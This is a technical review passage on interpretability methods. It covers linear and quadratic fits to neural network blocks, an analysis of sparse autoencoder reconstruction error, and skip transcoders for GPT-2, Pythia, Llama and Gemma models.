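The affine fit to the MNIST network turns 784 pixel values into ten class scores. Belrose and Rigg used the singular value decomposition of its matrix to look for the parts of an image that the network depends on. With ten outputs, the decomposition has ten terms,

$$A=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sigma_i\,v_iu_i^T,$$

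where $u_i$ is a direction in pixel space, $v_i$ is a pattern of class scores and $\sigma_i$ is the gain from one to the other. They removed the $k$ directions with the largest gains from every test image by replacing $x$ with

$$x-\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i(u_i^Tx),$$

and ran the original ReLU network on the results.

Removing four directions reduced the network's accuracy to below 50 percent. Removing all ten brought it close to chance, which is 10 percent for ten digits, although a person can still read the altered images. The accuracy of the affine and quadratic fits fell at almost the same rate as the network's.

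Removing all ten directions had to reduce the affine fit to chance, because it then gives every image the same ten scores. The ReLU network could have stayed above chance, because its hidden units still receive the other 774 dimensions of the image. Yet removing this small set of directions, which the fit picked out using the network's weights and the mean and covariance of each digit's images, was enough to destroy the network's accuracy too.

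The experiment is evidence against the network classifying digits nonlinearly from directions the affine fit ignores, since such a network should have kept some of its accuracy. It does not show that the linear component does the classifying, because removing a direction from the input also removes everything nonlinear that the network computes from it. For example, the linear share of $f(x)=x^3$ with a standard normal input is 0.60, but setting $x$ to zero eliminates the whole function.

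Even that conclusion depends on how the network handles unfamiliar images. Removing the ten directions also removes the average image's components along them, so the altered images differ systematically from the training images. The network's hidden units might fail on the altered images even if those images still contain enough information. Replacing each component with its average over the training images would avoid this shift, and removing ten other directions with similar variance would test whether these ten matter more than others. Keeping only the ten directions and discarding the other 774 would test whether the ten are sufficient.

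The order of removal is also somewhat arbitrary. A direction with a large gain has little effect if images hardly vary along it, and the gains include changes that raise all ten scores equally, which can't affect the predicted digit.

Belrose and Rigg also drew the matrix's coefficients for the digit 3 as an image. In an extra-long training run, the shape of a 3 was easiest to make out between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps, after which the network began to overfit. The coefficients can be drawn this way because the network's inputs are pixels. A transformer block's inputs have no natural display as an image, so its singular vectors must be interpreted another way.

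### Looking for products in the remainder

When an affine map fits a block poorly, most of the block's computation is in the remainder. Whipp tested whether a few multiplications could account for it. He froze the exact affine fit of each feed-forward block and added a rank-16 bilinear term, which is a sum of 16 products:

$$\hat f(x)=Ax+b+\sum_{k=1}^{16}c_k\,(p_k^Tx)(q_k^Tx).$$

Each product is two weighted sums of the inputs multiplied together, and it is added to the output along a direction $c_k$. Whipp trained only the product term and stopped when the held-out score was best, so the gain in $R^2$ could not be negative.

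The median gain over the 36 blocks of GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m was less than 0.01, and the largest was 0.126. The table compares some of the gains with the size of the remainder.

| Block | Variance left by the affine fit | Gain in $R^2$ | Share of the remainder explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, block 2 | 0.34 | 0.126 | 37% |
| llama, block 1 | 0.53 | 0.078 | 15% |
| Pythia, block 7 | 0.22 | 0.036 | 16% |
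| llama, block 4 | 0.61 | 0.004 | under 1% |
| GPT-2, block 8 | 0.78 | 0.008 or less | 1% or less |

The correlation between the gain and the size of the remainder was 0.004 across all blocks. It was 0.46 within Pythia, mainly because of blocks 1 and 2, and close to zero within the other two models. The gated blocks of llama-160m multiply pairs of hidden values by design, but the products did not help more there than elsewhere.

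Adding the products sometimes improved predictions considerably even when it raised $R^2$ only slightly. In Pythia's block 1, linear replacement increased perplexity by 63 points, but adding the products reduced that increase to 33. In block 2, the increase fell from 56 points to 27. As in llama-160m, the benefit was mostly in early blocks.

Whipp concludes that the remainder is mostly not "low-order multiplicative" and suggests that it is higher-order or distributed over many units. It would contain few quadratic terms if it were higher-order, but it could be entirely quadratic if it were distributed.

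### Why the MNIST network looks more quadratic

Quadratic functions explained over 95 percent of the variance in the MNIST network's outputs. The contrast with Whipp's blocks is not due to depth, because a feed-forward block and the MNIST network each have one hidden layer.

The number of products might explain all of it. For each output, Belrose and Rigg's quadratic had a separate coefficient for each of 307,720 products of pixels. A full quadratic fit to a block of width 768 would have 295,296 products and about 227 million coefficients, whereas Whipp's bilinear term had 37,632 parameters.

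A fit limited to 16 products can miss most of a quadratic remainder. For a wide ReLU layer with random weights and standard normal inputs, an affine map explains 73 percent of the variance and a full quadratic explains 97 percent. The quadratic part is a sum of one squared term per hidden unit. With 3,072 equally important units, 16 products can capture roughly 16 terms, or about half a percent of the quadratic part. The gain in $R^2$ would be around 0.001, even though nearly all of the remainder is quadratic. A median gain below 0.01 is therefore what a quadratic remainder spread over many units would produce.

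Whipp's controls support the distributed reading. He replaced blocks with a smaller GELU network with 768 hidden units. This raised $R^2$ from 0.736 to 0.768 in GPT-2's block 10, or about 12 percent of the remainder, and from 0.402 to 0.483 in llama-160m's block 1, or about 14 percent. The GPT-2 block is itself a GELU network with 3,072 hidden units, so a network of the same type with a quarter of the units left most of the remainder unexplained. Adding explicit products to the small network changed $R^2$ by 0.003 or less. Because small replacements of any type did badly, the failure of 16 products is less specific evidence against multiplication.

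The activations could also make transformer blocks less quadratic. A quadratic function fits a ReLU well when the unit is active on half of its inputs, but poorly when it is rarely active. For example, if the pre-activation is Gaussian with a mean two standard deviations below zero, the unit is active on 2.3 percent of inputs. The best line then explains 9 percent of the output variance, and the best quadratic explains only 35 percent. If many units in a language model respond to few tokens, higher-degree terms will matter more than they do in the MNIST network.

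The two tests also used different kinds of data. Belrose and Rigg scored their fits on samples from a Gaussian mixture that imitates MNIST, while Whipp used recorded activations with extreme outliers.

Raising the rank of the quadratic fit would help to distinguish these explanations. 15,000 tokens are too few for a full quadratic fit, but for Gaussian inputs, the quadratic part of a one-hidden-layer network can be fitted using only the squares of its pre-activations. For GPT-2, one could add the 3,072 squared pre-activations as extra inputs to the least-squares fit and record perhaps 100,000 tokens. A large improvement in the fit would mean that the remainder is quadratic but spread over many directions.

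### The errors of sparse autoencoders

Researchers have also split functions that they trained themselves as tools for interpretability. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) from the previous section is one of these tools. To rebuild a model's internal vector $x$, it first computes a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and then uses them as weights on a large set of learned directions:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{Sae}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

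The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions, often called features or latents. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping the number of active features low, either through a penalty or by allowing only the $k$ largest activations. An autoencoder might have 16,000 features, with about 60 active on a typical token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

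A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs an activation $x$ perfectly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error $e(x)=x-\mathrm{Sae}(x)$, where $\mathrm{Sae}(x)$ is the reconstruction. Using published autoencoders for Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted an affine map from $x$ to $e(x)$ on 150,000 tokens and tested it on another 97,000. Because $x$ has fewer than 5,000 coordinates, overfitting should have lowered the held-out $R^2$ by less than 0.04.

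The $R^2$, averaged over coordinates without weighting by variance, ranged from 0.15 to 0.72. It was lower for autoencoders with more features or more active features. The map did more than correct shrinkage, which made the reconstructions about 10 percent too short. If it had only corrected shrinkage, the predicted error would have pointed in almost the same direction as $x$, with a cosine near 1, but the cosine was about 0.5.

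Engels and colleagues then measured the share of the variance of $x$ that remained unexplained after adding the predicted error to the reconstruction, which they call $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$. If an autoencoder leaves 20 percent of the variance unexplained and a linear map predicts half of that error, $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ is 0.10. In the middle layers they examined, $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ stayed roughly constant as autoencoders of similar sparsity got wider, while the linear part of the error shrank. At some other layers, it fell slightly. They infer that making autoencoders larger may never remove the nonlinear part of the error.

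They also predicted the squared length of the error with a linear function of $x$, with an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95. Although squaring is nonlinear, a linear function can match a squared length exactly for some distributions of inputs. For example, suppose $x$ is the sum of two perpendicular features, each either absent or present at a fixed strength, which is 2 for the first and 3 for the second. Its squared length is then 0, 4, 9 or 13, and $2x_1+3x_2$ gives exactly these values. If $x$ were standard normal, its squared length would have no linear component. The high $R^2$ is therefore evidence about how activations are distributed, and it fits the idea that they are sums of sparse features.

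Engels and colleagues extend this argument to features whose strengths vary. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, they report a correlation of about 0.73 between the squared length and its best linear prediction. But their formula gives $6/\sqrt{44}\approx0.90$, so the argument is somewhat stronger than they state.

### Do linear and nonlinear errors differ in kind?

Engels and colleagues found that, across 329 autoencoders, the squared length of the linear part of the error was easier to predict from $x$ than that of the nonlinear part. They take this as a sign that the nonlinear part contains fewer features the autoencoder has not learned yet.

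They then trained a new autoencoder on each part, using a case where the two parts were about equal in size. The one trained on linear error left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for the one trained on nonlinear error. Its features also scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability, measured by how well a language model could predict from a short description where each feature would be active.

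These differences are consistent but small. We would also expect some difference from the definitions, because the linear error is a matrix times $x$ and so inherits any sparse structure in $x$. Both new autoencoders failed to explain more than half of the variance, so neither part consists mainly of features that are easy to learn.

Adding either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction recovered the language model's lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part. Leaving out the nonlinear part therefore also hurts performance.

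Engels and colleagues model the autoencoder's error as coming from three sources: features the autoencoder has not learned, a dense part of $x$ that no small set of features can represent, and errors the autoencoder introduces in the features it has learned. They suggest that the first two mostly end up in the linear error and the third in the nonlinear error.

A sparse autoencoder's error is $x-\mathrm{Sae}(x)$, where $x$ is its input. Since $x$ is a linear function of itself, the nonlinear part of the error is exactly the autoencoder's own nonlinear part with its sign reversed. A large nonlinear error therefore doesn't mean that the language model stores information in a nonlinear way.

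But an autoencoder's error can be nonlinear even when it reproduces its learned features perfectly. Suppose that activations in a plane are equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$, and that each is a separate feature. An autoencoder that has learned only the first would output $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),0)$, which reproduces $(1,0)$ and gives zero for the others. Its error consists entirely of unlearned features, yet about 9 percent of the error's variance is nonlinear, because there are more features than dimensions and no affine map can reproduce the learned feature while giving zero for all the others.

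Engels and colleagues found something similar in a simulation. They built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and simulated an autoencoder that represented some of the features exactly. Although the simulation had no dense part and no introduced error, the reconstruction plus the linear prediction did not explain the constant share of the variance that their model predicts. The share was smallest when the autoencoder represented an intermediate number of features.

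The model did better on artificial activations made from the outputs of a real autoencoder. When noise of known size was added to the activations and to the reconstructions, the estimates of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the true amounts, and the estimates of the introduced error had a correlation of 0.90. Whether nonlinear error can be interpreted as introduced error therefore depends on how the features are arranged.

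They also tried to reduce the nonlinear error. Searching more thoroughly for the best feature weights reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed the nonlinear error, which suggests that a weak encoder is not its main cause. The outputs of autoencoders on earlier parts of the model predicted 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the same split to autoencoders trained on clinical text, using Gemma 2 9B. A linear map predicted less of their error than of the general-purpose autoencoders' error, and their overall error was smaller. This supports the idea that linear error contains learnable features, since autoencoders that devote all their features to one subject left less of it. The nonlinear result is harder to interpret because the paper reports a higher $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ and describes it as a share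 of the error, while Engels and colleagues define it relative to the variance of $x$. Under their definition, a rise would mean that the specialised autoencoders leave more nonlinear error, but a share of the error can rise just because the linear part has shrunk.

### Giving the linear part its own path

Engels and colleagues suggest that future autoencoders could include a low-rank, dense linear path alongside the sparse features. The rank must be low because an unrestricted matrix could copy $x$ straight to the output, leaving nothing for the features to reconstruct.

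A transcoder does not have this problem. It has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a block's output from the block's input, and copying the input does not solve that task. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added an unrestricted matrix to it and called the result a skip transcoder. One version keeps the $k$ largest features:

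$$\hat f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x+b_1)+W_{\text{skip}}\,x+b_2.$$

The purpose of the matrix is to get around a limit on rank. When a transcoder has 32 active features, small changes to its input can move its output in at most 32 directions. The linear part of a feed-forward block can use far more, and in Pythia-160m's block 0 it has an effective rank of 376. A single matrix can represent all of these directions.

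Paulo and colleagues compared autoencoders and transcoders of three sizes by how interpretable their features were and how much inserting them raised the model's loss. Skip transcoders gave the best trade-off. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) used skip transcoders in its experiments on a model with 135 million parameters. It reports that plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than autoencoders and that the skip matrix fixes this.

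The skip transcoder's extra matrix did not lower the interpretability scores, but those scores cover only the sparse features, not what the matrix computes. A skip transcoder could therefore improve its reconstruction by moving part of the computation into a dense matrix that nobody has explained.

Even with the improved reconstruction, replacing part of a model with a skip transcoder can worsen the model's performance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, trained a skip transcoder on the feed-forward block in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features of which 32 were active at a time. Replacing that one block with the transcoder raised the model's loss to the level of a Pythia checkpoint trained on a quarter of the data.

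Paulo and Belrose then had a language model predict each feature's activity from a written description. Replacing every feature's activity with these predictions raised the loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 10 to 15 percent of the data, about the same as setting the block's output to zero. They treat a zero output as equivalent to predicting that every feature is inactive. But when every feature in a skip transcoder is inactive, it still outputs $W_{\text{skip}}x+b_2$, an affine replacement for the block. Measuring the loss with only this affine part would show how much of the transcoder's performance comes from its sparse features.

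### Why the skip matrix is not the linear component

It is tempting to read $W_{\text{skip}}$ as the linear part of the block and the features as the nonlinear part, but training does not enforce this division. Let $s(x)$ be the sparse part of the transcoder, and let $A_s$ be the matrix of its own best affine fit. For any given $s$, the best skip matrix is the least-squares fit to what $s$ leaves over, $f(x)-s(x)$. Because the fit to a difference is the difference of the fits,

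$$W_{\text{skip}}=A-A_s.$$

It equals the block's fitted matrix $A$ only if the sparse part has no linear component, but sparse features generally have one. For example, the least-squares fit to a single ReLU with a standard normal input has a slope of 0.5.

The skip matrix is not even unique. Suppose the block computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for a standard normal input and the transcoder's features are also ReLUs. The transcoder can reproduce the block exactly in several ways:

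| Skip slope | Features | Average number active |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 0.5 |
| 1 | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | $\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | 1 |

The last row uses the least-squares slope and needs twice as many active features. Sparse training therefore favours the other two solutions, and which one it reaches may depend on the random starting weights. Freezing the skip matrix at $A$ would make it easy to interpret as the linear component, but the description of the rest would be less sparse.

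In all three rows, the skip matrix plus the linear part of the features equals $A$, provided that the skip matrix is optimal. The transcoder's remaining error is then purely nonlinear. Training may stop short of the optimum because gradient descent converges slowly along input directions with little variance. Fitting an affine map to the error would reveal any linear part that the transcoder still misses.

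The starting values also don't determine how the linear part is divided between the features and the skip matrix. Paulo and Belrose set $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ to zero and $b_2$ to the block's average output, so training starts from the constant component. Training then updates the features and the skip matrix at the same time, and both can fit some of the linear part.

### Skip transcoders for larger models

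Google DeepMind (2025) released skip transcoders for the Gemma 3 models in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes them. The transcoders cover every layer of five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and each configuration comes in versions with and without the skip matrix.

McDougall and colleagues give two reasons for including a skip matrix. Feed-forward blocks may behave partly linearly, and they may also rotate or otherwise transform features that earlier layers have already computed. They argue that if the skip matrix carries these over, the sparse features can mainly represent "genuinely new or nonlinear structure". The ReLU example shows that training can produce this result but does not guarantee it. Since they released matched pairs with and without the skip matrix, other researchers can check whether the features of the skip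 versions have smaller linear components.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a skip path matters much for predictions. In the feed-forward blocks of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active hidden units, typically around 50, and set the rest to zero. They then trained a matrix to correct the output, and in some versions added a skip matrix from the block's input.

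The skip matrix lowered the fraction of variance unexplained but did not bring the model's predictions closer to the original's, as measured by KL divergence. Even without it, the pruned blocks gave better predictions than transcoders did. The first matrix may already have supplied whatever linear correction the predictions needed, so a skip matrix might still help ordinary transcoders. However, a lower reconstruction error is not enough to justify adding one.

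Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the Jacobians of the block and the transcoder to test whether the two respond similarly to small input changes. They flattened each Jacobian into a vector and computed the cosine between the two vectors. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was only about 0.3. Features that closely matched a single hidden unit of the block accounted for nearly all of this agreement, and the other features alone reached about 0.05.

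Those other features also varied between training runs. Two transcoders with a million features each, trained from different random weights, had only about 22,000 features in common, roughly half of which matched single hidden units. If a skip transcoder's features vary as much, its skip matrix may vary too, because the matrix supplies whatever linear part the features leave out.

A skip matrix adds the same matrix to the transcoder's Jacobian at every input. It can therefore correct an average mismatch between the transcoder's Jacobian and the block's, but not one that changes from token to token.
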